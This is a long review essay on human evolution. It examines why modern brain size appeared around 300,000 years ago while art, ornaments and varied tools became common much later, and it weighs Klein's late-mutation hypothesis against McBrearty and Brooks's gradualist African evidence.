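# The gap between modern brain size and modern behavior in human evolution

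## When brains reached modern size and when modern behavior appears

Fossils show that the brain in the human lineage grew about fourfold over seven million years and reached roughly its present size by about 300 ka (thousand years ago). Art, ornaments and fast-changing tools become common only much later, about 50–40 ka on the traditional reading. The lag is the time between the first brains of modern size and the first regular evidence of modern behavior. Researchers disagree about its cause, and about whether there was much of a lag at all. Some think the brain's organization changed late, long after its volume had settled. Others hold that the lag is largely an artifact of using Europe's past to interpret Africa's. A third group argues that large brains were in place early and that culture and social life then determined how fast modern behavior developed.

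Archaeologists divide most of this period by its stone tools. In Africa, the Middle Stone Age lasted from about 300 to 30 ka, and its toolmakers typically struck flakes from carefully prepared stone cores. The Later Stone Age followed, with very small stone tools. Europe and western Asia have their own sequence, in which the Upper Paleolithic began about 50–40 ka and is rich in art, ornaments and bone tools.

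Anatomical modernity means having a skeleton like that of living people, including a rounded braincase, a small face and a chin. Behavioral modernity is a looser and much-disputed term for the behaviors, such as art, ornament and varied technology, that supposedly mark people like us. Much of the evidence for it consists of material symbols, which are objects such as beads, pigments and engravings that carry social meaning. The claim that behavioral modernity appeared abruptly about 50,000–40,000 years ago is called the human revolution.

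### What an endocast can show

Brains rot, so researchers estimate their size from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the braincase. Some endocasts form naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens. Otherwise researchers make a physical cast or, more often now, build a digital one from a CT scan. They measure the volume of a physical cast by the water it displaces, and software computes the volume of a digital one. The two methods usually agree, but Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) report in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* that for one skull from Ngawi in Java, water displacement gave 870 milliliters (ml) and a digital cast gave 959 ml. They suspect that the condition of the fossil usually matters more than the method, since most skulls need some reconstruction before they can be measured.

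The cavity is also slightly larger than the brain. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) cites a conversion in which the brain fills 92 percent of the cavity. The volumes below are for the cavity.

An endocast gives a reliable measure of brain volume. It also preserves the brain's outer shape and some faint impressions of its folds, but the anthropologist Simon Neubauer writes in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that it is "mute about internal brain organization". It doesn't show how many neurons the brain had or how they connected. According to Tattersall and colleagues, the specialists who interpret the folds disagree with one another even more than others in their field do. Correcting brain volume for body size is also hard, because a skull is rarely found with enough of the skeleton to estimate body size.

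### Brain size from australopiths to living people

The table gives average volumes that Tattersall and colleagues compiled. For comparison, a chimpanzee averages about 405 ml.

| Group | Approximate age | Mean (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
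| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million years | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million years to 110 ka | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* (Africa and Europe) | 600–200 ka | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175–40 ka | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Paleolithic | after 50 ka | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

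The samples are small for every group except living people, and brain size grew less steadily than a list of averages suggests. Australopiths, the small-brained upright walkers of Africa, show little brain growth for well over a million years, even after stone tools appear. African skulls from between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago show no consistent increase either. Tattersall and colleagues find that most of the growth came when new species appeared, and that brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and Asia.

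Some lineages never evolved large brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300 ka with a brain of 465 to 560 ml, when other people on the continent had brains nearly three times as large. Neanderthals are harder to reconcile with the idea that brain size explains behavior. Using a larger sample than Tattersall's, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues found an average of 1,458 ml for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last Ice Age and 1,459 ml for later Neanderthals.

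### Jebel Irhoud and the shape of the braincase

The date of 300 ka for the first modern-sized brains in our species comes mainly from Jebel Irhoud, a hill in Morocco. Miners found a nearly complete skull there in 1961, and the researchers who first described it thought it was an African Neanderthal about 40,000 years old. A later attempt to date one of the fossils directly gave about 160 ka. After new excavations, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, reported the remains of at least five people (three adults, an adolescent and a child of about seven and a half) from a layer with Middle Stone Age tools. Thermoluminescence, which measures the radiation a mineral has absorbed since it was last hot, gave an age of 315 ± 34 ka.

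The fossils' faces fall well within the variation of living people, but their braincases are long and low, more like a Neanderthal's. The two measurable skulls have modern volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both above the average for people today.

In 2018 Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz asked when the braincase changed from long to round, and they called this roundness globularity. They made digital endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and compared them with endocasts of Neanderthals, older members of the genus *Homo* and 89 present-day people. The inside of a skull is smooth and has few landmarks, so they placed hundreds of matching measurement points across each surface and compared the endocasts statistically.

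The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* reports that brain size was within the present range from the beginning, while brain shape became modern gradually. Only skulls younger than 35,000 years are as round as those of living people. The fossils from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, which are about 100,000 years old, are less round, although most textbooks call them anatomically modern. Neubauer would therefore drop the phrase "anatomically modern humans."

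The team concluded that the modern shape evolved between about 100 and 35 ka, but the sample has a gap covering most of that period. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), the oldest skulls go back to 315 ka, four date to between 120 and 115 ka, and the rest to between 36 and 8 ka. None come from the nearly 80,000 years between the last two groups. The last long braincases date from before this gap and the first fully round ones from after it, so the study can't determine when in the gap the final change happened or whether it took 60,000 years or 5,000. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain caused the change at all. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, attribute the long adult braincase to the growth of a larger face.

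### Brains and artifacts over two million years

The two records look less mismatched over a much longer timescale. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) compares the volumes of 193 fossil skulls, dated between 7.3 million and 10,000 years ago, with the main steps in technology. The skulls average 454 ml before the genus *Homo*, 1,012 ml in early and middle *Homo*, and 1,443 ml in Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* together. Weber fitted a line whose slope could change at dates estimated from the data. The slope rose from 25 to 431 ml per million years about 2.1 million years ago, and rose again about 113,000 years ago.

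Artifacts seem to become more sophisticated as brains grow. Stone tools become more common about two million years ago. Symmetrical hand axes appear by 1.7 million years ago, wooden spears and the regular use of fire by about 300,000 years ago, and the first material symbols later. Weber concludes that brains and culture developed together, driven by growing mental ability.

The statistics support less than that. The study's strong correlation, 0.837, is between a skull's volume and its age, so it shows only that later skulls tend to be larger. Weber did not measure the artifacts, because there is "no metric scale" on which to compare a hand axe with an ivory figurine, and instead matched the two records by eye. Any two things that increase over two million years will match in this loose way, so the match does not show whether larger brains produced better tools, better tools supplied the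 food that larger brains need, or something else, such as a changing climate, caused both. The order of events is fairly clear in only one case, and it conflicts with a simple version of Weber's account, since the earliest stone tools are hundreds of thousands of years older than any sign of brain expansion.

The second bend is also less certain than the first. Its estimated date is 113,000 years ago, with a standard error of 64,000 years, and Weber cites figures in which the brains of *Homo sapiens* shrank slightly over this period, from 1,536 ml (200–76 ka) to 1,474 ml (75–27 ka). The apparent speed-up more likely reflects a change in the mix of skulls, because the earlier part of the sample includes smaller-brained species and the later part is mostly Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. In any case, a trend across two million years is too coarse to establish what happened in the last 300,000,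 when brain volume hardly rose and behavior changed a great deal.

### Did brains shrink after the Ice Age?

Brain volume may even have decreased. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) applied a method similar to Weber's to 985 skulls. It found that brain size grew faster from 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly from about 1.5 million years ago, and began to fall sharply only 3,000 years ago. The paper proposes that people in large societies could store knowledge outside their own heads and make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy. It compares these societies to ant colonies, which also solve problems collectively.

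Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample. More than half of the skulls (578) came from two modern collections and dated to the last 100 years of a timeline of almost ten million years. Only 23 skulls represented the period from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago, when the change was supposed to have happened, and they came from places as far apart as England, Kenya and China. When they averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls into 100-year steps, so that no one period would dominate, the drop disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable over the last 300 ka".

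In their reply, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues conceded that the sample was heavily weighted toward recent people. They removed one of the two collections, added skulls from the period that had few, and argued that averaging by century gives a single odd skull the same weight as hundreds of others. They also pointed out that the evidence for shrinkage does not depend on the method used to date it. Brain volume averaged 1,458 ml in Ice Age *Homo sapiens* and 1,304 ml in recent people in the revised sample, and a difference of 100 to 150 ml remains when other large modern collections replace theirs.

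The evidence so far suggests that human brains did shrink, but the date of the reduction is uncertain. Measurements made over nearly a century by different people on different continents show a decline, though the Ice Age skulls are few and do not come from the same mix of regions as the modern ones. In *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, the paleoanthropologist Chris Stringer places the decline within the past 10,000 to 20,000 years and attributes part of it to smaller bodies. De Caro (2024), in a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk*, still saw little consensus on how brain size had evolved.

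Neither camp finds any upward trend in the brain volume of *Homo sapiens* between 300 ka and the end of the Ice Age. This matters more for the lag than their disagreement, because it means that any changes in human behavior during that time occurred without an increase in brain size.

### The length of the lag

In the classic picture, people made stone tools that changed slowly for most of the Middle Stone Age and its European counterpart, and they left few surviving ornaments or images. Then, about 50–40 ka, personal ornaments, bone tools and new kinds of stone tool suddenly became more common. Flutes and carved figurines from Geißenklösterle in Germany date to about 42 ka, and paintings on a cave wall in Borneo are more than 40,000 years old. Older African finds complicate this picture, but it is why the lag between modern brain size and modern behavior came to be seen as a puzzle.

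The length of the lag depends on when brains reached modern size. Estimates range from about 500 to 150 ka, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as modern.

One possible test of modern brain size is whether a skull falls within the range of living people. Discover's *Getting Inside the Head of Homo Naledi* gives that range, from the 2018 Leipzig study, as 1,082 to 1,832 ml. The test is generous, since all six *Homo heidelbergensis* skulls in the table pass it. That species goes back to about 600 ka, which makes the lag before modern behavior some 550,000 years. The largest *Homo erectus* skull from Zhoukoudian in China, at 1,225 ml and about 770 ka, would also pass, though few people would call that individual modern in any other respect.

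A stricter criterion for modern brain size is a volume near today's average. *Homo heidelbergensis*, at 1,227 ml, falls about 100 ml short, so the natural starting point becomes the skulls from Jebel Irhoud. The lag before modern behavior is then about 265,000 years, plus or minus 34,000 years because of uncertainty in the date, but this estimate depends on just two skulls from one site.

The latest date for modern brain size comes from Herto in Ethiopia, where Zollikofer and colleagues found brains of that size at 160 ka. Counting from then shortens the lag to about 110,000 years. But Herto shows only that brains had reached this size by then, and given the Moroccan skulls, there is little reason to treat that date as the beginning. The lag shrinks most when it is measured from modern brain shape instead of size. The fully rounded braincase appeared somewhere between 100 and 35 ka, so by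 that measure there may be no lag to explain.

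## The case for a late change in the brain

The rounding of the braincase is the only visible change in the brain that might be recent enough to explain the lag. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, argued for a late change in the brain more than twenty years before the 2018 study of that rounding, basing his case mainly on artifacts.

### Klein's argument

In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, Klein (1995) listed ten changes that archaeologists can detect from 50–40 ka onward. The table compares them with his account of how people lived before then, especially in Africa between about 100 and 60 ka.

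| | Before | From 50–40 ka |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | Few types, with little variation between regions or over time | More types in more standard forms, with rapid change and regional differences |
| Bone, ivory and shell | Rarely worked into formal tools | Points, awls, needles and pins |
| Art and ornament | No undisputed examples | First undisputed examples |
| Campsites | Little or no sign of structures | Elaborate hearths and the ruins of structures |
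| Source of stone | Mostly local | Large amounts from scores or even hundreds of kilometers away |
| Burial | Occasional and simple | Fairly elaborate graves and other signs of ritual |
| Food | Large mammals, but no fish | Fish, and better ways of getting food generally |
| Population | Very sparse | Close to the density of recent hunter-gatherers, with settlement of the coldest parts of Eurasia |

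Klein acknowledged that the earlier Africans flaked stone skillfully, made fire when they wanted it, and collected minerals that they could have used as pigment. He called them "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern". He also thought the new behaviors had spread in the order one would expect if people with a new advantage were moving out of Africa. Ostrich eggshell beads and Later Stone Age tools appear at Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya by about 46 ka. Similar signs appear in southeastern Europe at about 43 ka and in western Europe two or three thousand years after that.

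As Klein reads the record, anatomy and behavior changed slowly and together for more than two million years. The first stone tools appear at about the time brains began to get larger in the genus *Homo*, and hand axes at about the same time as *Homo ergaster*, a taller African species with a larger brain. After about 50 ka, anatomy hardly changed while behavior changed faster and faster. Klein infers that a final change in the brain made people much better able to innovate, which from then on let them adapt through culture instead of through their bodies.

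In a 2000 article, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he attributed both modern behavior and the spread of modern humans to "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation". Because modern culture depends so heavily on language, his best guess was that the mutation made modern speech possible, with its rapid stream of distinct sounds. He admitted that the evidence for this was circumstantial and fragmentary.

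Klein accepted that brains in both Africa and Eurasia had reached roughly their present volume before 150 ka, some 100,000 years before the change in behavior he wanted to explain. A late change in the brain therefore had to be in its internal structure, and a skull preserves very little of that. He conceded that the idea was "very difficult to test", and that nobody knew whether the different shapes of Neanderthal and modern skulls reflected any difference in how the brains worked.

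Klein still preferred the mutation hypothesis to the main alternative, that people had long had the capacity for modern behavior and began to use it after some social or technological change. He called that account "more circular" than his own because it doesn't explain why society or technology should have changed so suddenly. He has a point, because mutations arise by chance and don't need an earlier social change to trigger them. But he infers the mutation from the same artifacts he uses it to explain, so the argument needs independent support from fossils or genes.

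His account of the two rates is also in tension with his own dates. By those dates, people with modern or nearly modern skeletons were living in Africa by 100 ka and behaving much like Neanderthals. Anatomy had therefore changed without a matching change in behavior at least 50,000 years before the break he emphasizes.

### Tattersall's earlier reorganization

Ian Tattersall, a paleoanthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, agrees that symbolic thought needed a change in the brain's organization, but he puts the change much earlier. In *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens* (2008), he proposes that the genetic reorganization that produced our species' distinctive skeleton, between about 200 and 150 ka, also altered the brain. In his account, this made no difference to behavior until tens of thousands of years later, when people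 discovered they could think symbolically, most likely by inventing language. Biologists call the use of an existing trait for a new function exaptation. Tattersall's example is feathers, which the ancestors of birds had for millions of years before they flew.

He also reads the earlier record in the opposite way from Klein, arguing that new technologies do not usually arrive with new species. Small-brained bipeds probably made the first stone tools, and *Homo ergaster* at first kept making the same simple flakes as its predecessors. He finds this unsurprising, since an inventor has to belong to the same species as his or her parents. In his view, a delay between a new kind of brain and a new kind of behavior is normal, and no second mutation is needed to explain the delay before 50 ka.

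Tattersall also has three more specific objections to Klein. First, a mutation at 50 ka would have had to change the brain while leaving no mark on the skeleton. Second, people who carried it would have had to replace physically identical people across the Old World in a very short time. This objection is weakened by the fact that a useful gene can also spread through interbreeding. Third, Klein's date casts doubt on older African objects that look symbolic, such as the engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa.

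Tattersall's version fits those objects better but is at least as hard to test as Klein's. If the brain changed tens of thousands of years before behavior did, archaeologists have nothing from that period to look for. His version also assumes that the modern skeleton appeared in a single short burst. The Jebel Irhoud fossils, which Hublin and his team described nine years later, combine a nearly modern face with a long, low braincase, so at least the skull seems to have become modern in stages. That makes it harder to identify one event that could have reorganized the brain along with the bones.

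### What a rounder skull might mean

The best fossil evidence for a late reorganization is the brain's rounder shape. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, point out that this shape develops before birth and in early infancy, when the brain is growing fast and forming many of its connections. A change in adult shape could therefore indicate different wiring. Yet Fisher and Gunz (2018), in *Frequently asked questions*, say only that the shape "might reflect altered neural architecture". They add that the underlying changes are still hard to identify without fossil brain tissue.

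The timing only partly fits Klein's proposal, because the last stage of rounding may well fall near 50 ka, but the process was gradual and Klein proposed a sudden change. Inverse reports that the 2018 team saw the human revolution as the point at which gradual changes had added up to modern behavior. Much of the rounding may also have happened far earlier. A skull from Border Cave in South Africa, probably between 170,000 and 82,000 years old, is already close to the modern shape, although nobody knows exactly where in the cave it lay.

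The face, rather than the brain, may have changed the shape of the braincase. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, around the time the first permanent molars come in, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early *Homo sapiens* had differently shaped brains, the difference should already be visible at that age. To test this, Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skulls of an adult and a child of six or seven from Herto, and compared them and other early fossils with 125 recent skulls. The inner braincases of the fossil children did not differ significantly in shape from those of recent children (p = 0.36), but those of the adults did (p = 0.002).

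The team concluded that the brain was already structurally modern by 160 ka. In this account, the braincase became rounder later because faces shrank, perhaps as people ate softer food or needed less oxygen. Across all the recent and fossil skulls, the size of the braincase relative to the face accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape.

This is good evidence that the face mattered, but weaker evidence that the brain stayed the same. The comparison included only three fossil children, too few to rule out a modest difference, and they fell at the edge of the range for living humans. The adults from Herto and Qafzeh fell outside that range even after the researchers corrected for face size. Zollikofer and his coauthors also warn against using shape alone to judge how the brain's function evolved. That warning applies to their own conclusion too, because a child's brain can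 have a modern shape without modern connections.

Geneticists have studied the problem in living people, whose braincases also vary in roundness. In *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of 33,951 British adults to score each person's braincase shape on a scale from the average Neanderthal to the average living human. They found genetic variants associated with the score in 28 regions of the genome. The genes involved tend to be active in the brain before birth and in early childhood, which fits the idea that roundness is related to brain development. Four of the regions also contain variants that earlier studies had linked to the shape of the face, mostly the nose.

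The team next tested whether the variants that affect roundness also affect 22 other traits, including diseases and mental abilities. They found a significant overlap only with a combined measure of reading and language skills, and not with general cognitive performance. Klein would have hoped for a link to language, but the genetic correlation was just 0.17, where 1 means that two traits have fully shared genetic influences. All the participants had European ancestry, and the genes behind small differences among living people need not be the ones that made the species round-headed. An earlier and much smaller study had found that two fragments of Neanderthal DNA are associated with slightly less round heads. Molz and colleagues saw the same tendency in the new sample, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

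### FOXP2 and the search for a gene

For a few years, a gene called FOXP2 seemed to be the one Klein needed. In 2001, researchers traced a severe speech disorder in a large family to a mutation in this gene. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, recounts that fifteen relatives over three generations had trouble making the rapid, coordinated mouth movements of speech, and also had trouble producing and understanding language. In 2002, two teams reported that the human version of the protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They also found signs of a selective sweep within the past 200,000 years. In a selective sweep, natural selection spreads a useful variant so quickly that the neighboring DNA spreads with it, leaving an unusual pattern of variation around the gene.

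Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* (2002) put the change at around 100,000 years ago. Klein said the finding showed that genes could have changed human thinking even after the brain had reached its modern size. He also predicted that the last important changes of this kind would date from roughly 50,000 years ago.

Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Derived FoxP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals*, found both amino acid changes in Neanderthal DNA. The simplest explanation is that the changes are older than the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, which the team dated to 300,000–400,000 years ago and later work places even earlier. That is far too early for the change Klein proposed. But the apparent sweep in living people still seemed recent. A research summary that Hawks quotes in *The FoxP2 protein sequence from Neandertals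 and Denisovans is shared by many people today* includes an estimate of 55,000 years ago, almost exactly the date Klein had predicted. Some geneticists suggested that selection had acted on a different part of the gene.

Mixing populations with different histories had produced the apparent sweep. The original analysis used 20 people and only part of the gene. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, repeated it on the whole gene in larger and more varied collections of genomes. They used Tajima's D, a statistic that becomes strongly negative when a stretch of DNA has more rare variants than expected. A sweep can cause this, but so can a population's history. When they pooled 53 genomes, about three quarters of them from people outside Africa, they got −1.31, low enough to look like selection. When they analyzed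 Africans and non-Africans separately, they got about −0.57 and −0.66, both within the normal range for the rest of the genome.

FOXP2 still matters for speech, since mutations in the gene disrupt it. Mice that carry the two human changes also show altered connections in some brain circuits. Living people have strikingly little Neanderthal DNA in the region around the gene, and Fisher says nobody yet knows why. But the gene provides no evidence of a change near 50 ka, and Fisher doubts that any single gene could explain human origins.

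Other candidates have a suitable function but are hard to date. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* examined ten genes linked to language impairment or dyslexia, including FOXP2. It found several apparent sweeps, all from after modern humans had separated from Neanderthals and their relatives. The sweeps could therefore have happened at any time in roughly the last half a million years, and Klein's period is a small part of that. Some of the variants are common only in certain populations, whereas a mutation that made modern behavior possible should be present in all populations.

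TKTL1 and NOVA1 come closer to meeting that requirement. Nearly all living people have a version of each gene that differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid. Laboratory experiments suggest that the modern version of TKTL1 increases the number of cells that produce neurons, and mice with the modern version of NOVA1 make different calls. The comparison with Neanderthals shows only that the modern versions became standard after the two lineages split. This probably happened earlier than Klein predicted, because people all over the world have these versions and their ancestral populations began to separate long before 50 ka. Both genes therefore fit Tattersall's timing better, although neither has any known connection to art or ornament.

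### Neanderthals and the Châtelperronian

Neanderthals are the clearest test of whether a large brain is enough for modern behavior. Their brains were as big as ours, but Klein and Tattersall both conclude from the artifacts that Neanderthals never behaved in a fully modern way. Tattersall describes their stone tools as exquisite but monotonous across a huge area and a very long time. They buried some of their dead and looked after disabled members of the group, but he sees almost nothing clearly symbolic in their record.

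If that is right, size alone cannot produce modern behavior. The same evidence is also a problem for explanations based on brain shape. About 100,000 years ago, the people of Qafzeh had rounder skulls than Neanderthals but made much the same stone tools as Neanderthals at nearby sites. Either the difference in shape had little effect on behavior, or stone tools are a poor guide to what a brain can do.

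Many researchers now think Neanderthals were more capable than this account implies, as Molz and colleagues note. The evidence includes eagle talons from Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years old, with cut marks and polish that suggest they were used as jewelry. Some cave paintings in Spain may be more than 64,000 years old, which would make Neanderthals the likely painters, but specialists dispute the dates.

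The longest argument concerns the Châtelperronian, a set of tools and ornaments from France and northern Spain. Klein dated it to a millennium or two somewhere between 42 and 36 ka, around the time modern humans were arriving in the area. It combines older kinds of stone tool with kinds typical of the Upper Paleolithic. At the Grotte du Renne, a cave southeast of Paris, excavators also found shaped bone tools, pendants made from animal teeth, and floors with postholes and mammoth tusks that probably mark where huts stood. Three human teeth from the same deposits look Neanderthal. At Saint-Césaire in western France, part of a Neanderthal skeleton lay with Châtelperronian stone tools.

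Klein called this "a major puzzle". He was tempted to think that Neanderthals had copied the newcomers, but that would mean their brains allowed them to behave in an Upper Paleolithic way. He could not convincingly explain why so few of them then adopted a way of life that was plainly better, or why they and their genes did not survive in greater numbers. In 1995 he saw no compelling fossil evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans had interbred, and suggested that a large, biologically based difference in behavior might have kept them apart. Ancient DNA has since changed part of the puzzle by showing that the two groups did interbreed.

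In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, Mellars (2002) describes how Neanderthals could have copied new techniques that reached them before the modern humans who invented them did. He thinks it highly improbable that Neanderthals independently invented the whole Upper Paleolithic way of life just as modern humans were spreading across Europe. Copying is weaker evidence against Klein's theory than invention would be, because what Klein denies is that Neanderthals could innovate. Still, Neanderthals who made and wore pendants presumably had some idea of what the pendants were for.

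Researchers are no longer certain that Neanderthals made all of this material. Neanderthal proteins and DNA identified in bone fragments from the Châtelperronian layers at the Grotte du Renne strengthen the case that Neanderthals made the objects there. But a later study of Saint-Césaire found no reliable link between the skeleton and the Châtelperronian tools, and a newborn's hip bone from the Grotte du Renne looks more like a modern human's than a Neanderthal's. Either group may have made the objects, or both may have used the cave. Klein's puzzle largely disappears if modern humans made the pendants, but if Neanderthals did, making ornaments did not require the change in the brain that he proposed.

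## The case that there was no revolution

Klein and Tattersall both try to explain why modern behavior came so long after large brains. The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks denied that there was a delay. In 2000 they published a paper of more than a hundred pages in the *Journal of Human Evolution*, presenting African evidence that they believed ruled out a human revolution.

### McBrearty and Brooks's argument

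If a single genetic change made modern behavior possible, the elements of that behavior should appear abruptly and together wherever people who carried the change lived. If people already had the ability and added inventions one at a time, the elements should appear at different dates in different places. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, found the second pattern in Africa, spread over more than 200,000 years.

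McBrearty and Brooks looked for signs of four abilities: abstract thought, planning, inventiveness and the use of symbols. The signs included blades and very small stone tools, bone tools, specialized hunting, fishing, settlement of new habitats, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration. All of these occur in the Middle Stone Age, tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution, but at sites far apart in space and time. They concluded that Africans built up this set of behaviors gradually and later carried it to other continents.

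The first Middle Stone Age tools appear at about the same time as African skulls that some researchers call *Homo helmei*, which look intermediate between older species and living people. If those skulls belong in *Homo sapiens*, as McBrearty and Brooks thought they might, then our species and its new technology both began at 300–250 ka, and there was no lag between them. The nearly modern faces found with Middle Stone Age tools at Jebel Irhoud later strengthened this argument. But the argument depends partly on defining the new stone tools as the start of modern behavior, and anyone who requires beads or pictures will still find a long gap.

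Europe's record does change abruptly, and McBrearty and Brooks explained this by migration. In their account, people from Africa arrived with a way of life that had taken a very long time to develop, and they replaced the Neanderthals. McBrearty and Brooks argued that "a profound Eurocentric bias" led the archaeologists who knew Europe best to mistake the arrival of a new population for a change in the whole species.

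Longa (2009), in *Una nota crítica sobre "La revolución que no fue"*, objects that hardly anyone held the view McBrearty and Brooks were attacking, that modern behavior began in Europe. They had named Jared Diamond, Richard Klein, Ofer Bar-Yosef and Paul Mellars as supporters of the human revolution, but Longa found that all four placed the origin of modern behavior outside Europe. Klein had written that the advance "occurred in Africa and not in Europe," and Bar-Yosef suggested East Africa or the Levant. Longa accepts McBrearty and Brooks's main finding, that modern behavior emerged gradually in Africa. The remaining dispute with Klein is over whether Africans changed quickly at about 50 ka or slowly from a much earlier date.

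Their two predictions are also harder to tell apart than they seem. A mutation takes time to spread, and Klein expected the new behaviors to reach western Europe several thousand years after Kenya. A scattered pattern could simply reflect how few African sites archaeologists have excavated. The dates are a better argument. If people were already making ornaments at 100 ka, they did not need a mutation at 50 ka to do it. This argument depends heavily on how reliable the early finds are.

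### Five markers, five different lags

The length of the lag varies greatly with the behavior chosen to mark its end. The table gives the lag for five common markers, measured from 300 ka, the approximate date of the first modern-sized brains in *Homo sapiens*.

| Marker | Earliest well-dated example | Age (ka) | Lag from 300 ka (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Olorgesailie, Kenya | 320–295 | 0–5,000 |
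| Stone carried 25 km or more | Olorgesailie, Kenya | 320–295 | 0–5,000 |
| Shell beads | Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | at least 142 | up to 158,000 |
| Engraving | Blombos Cave, South Africa | 100–77 | 200,000–223,000 |
| Figurative art | Leang Karampuang, Sulawesi | at least 51 | up to 249,000 |

New finds keep moving these dates back. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, gives an age of 45,500 years for the oldest known picture, a wild pig painted in another cave on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Researchers have since dated a scene of a pig with humanlike figures at Leang Karampuang to at least 51,200 years ago. A hand stencil from the same region is at least 67,800 years old, but most specialists would not call it figurative because it is an outline of a real hand.

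The table leaves out some older but more doubtful candidates. Pigment use in South Africa may go back 500,000 years. A single mussel shell from Java, about 540,000–440,000 years old, has carved lines that *Homo erectus* presumably made. If that shell counts as engraving, then engraving is older than our species and its lag is negative.

The markers that most clearly involve symbols come last. A painted pig clearly represents something, but red pigment has practical uses, for example as an adhesive, insect repellent or camouflage. A supporter of Klein could therefore accept the first two rows and still believe in a late change. The beads are harder to reconcile with that view because they are about 90,000 years older than the mutation he proposed.

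### Olorgesailie and Blombos Cave

Olorgesailie is a dry basin in the Rift Valley of southern Kenya, where people made hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years, mostly from stone they found nearby. In 2018 a team led by Brooks described later sites there, dated to between about 320 and 295 ka. The people at these sites had replaced large hand axes with points and with flakes struck from prepared cores. Some of the tools are obsidian, a volcanic glass that does not occur in the basin. Its chemistry matches outcrops at least 25 to 50 kilometers away, in several directions. The team also found lumps of red and black rock, some of which people had ground or scraped, apparently for pigment.

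McBrearty and Brooks would expect new technology, wider contacts and pigment at this date, and Olorgesailie has all three. The site gives less support to the idea that these developed gradually, because erosion removed most of the sediment laid down between about 500 and 320 ka. The hand axes come before this gap of some 180,000 years, and the new tools come after it. Nobody knows whether people traded for the obsidian or walked to the outcrops themselves, or what they colored with the pigment.

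Blombos Cave, on the southern coast of South Africa, has much stronger evidence of symbols. Most of it became known after McBrearty and Brooks had published, and Longa counts it in their favor. Longa lists 41 perforated shells, 39 from a layer about 75,000 years old and two from a layer about 78,000 years old. The shells come from a small sea snail, and many have worn patches where a string or another bead seems to have rubbed against them. Two pieces of ochre, an iron-rich rock, have crosshatched engravings about 77,000 years old, made on surfaces that had first been ground flat.

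Later excavations at Blombos uncovered more engraved pieces in several layers, the oldest about 100,000 years old. From the same early period, excavators found two abalone shells in which someone had mixed ochre with crushed bone and charcoal, along with the stones used to grind it. A stone flake with a crosshatched pattern drawn in ochre is about 73,000 years old. People at Blombos therefore engraved and drew similar designs over many generations, so the marks are unlikely to be idle scratching.

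### Klein's standard for early finds

Klein has long argued that a few early objects prove little. Over tens of thousands of years, natural damage makes some bones and stones look decorated, and objects from upper layers sometimes slip into lower ones. He wants many examples that follow a clear pattern and come from secure deposits, as they do in the Upper Paleolithic.

Klein applied this standard to Katanda, in the Semliki Valley of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Brooks and her colleagues had reported finely made barbed bone points there, probably used for spearing large catfish, and dated them to about 90 ka. Klein doubted that the points were that old. Other Middle Stone Age sites with well-preserved bone had nothing like them, while very similar points had been found at much later sites, including Ishango, a short distance up the valley. The dates also came from the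 surrounding sand and from animal teeth, and the points might have been younger than either.

Brooks's team replied that Katanda's barbed bone points came from three separate sites and that more than one dating method gave an early age. The best evidence on their side came from Blombos, where people shaped and polished bone points more than 70,000 years ago, so critics can no longer object that nobody in the Middle Stone Age made formal bone tools. Katanda's early date is still in some doubt, because the Blombos points have no barbs and nothing closely comparable to Katanda's appears for tens of thousands of years afterward, but McBrearty and Brooks's case no longer depends on Katanda.

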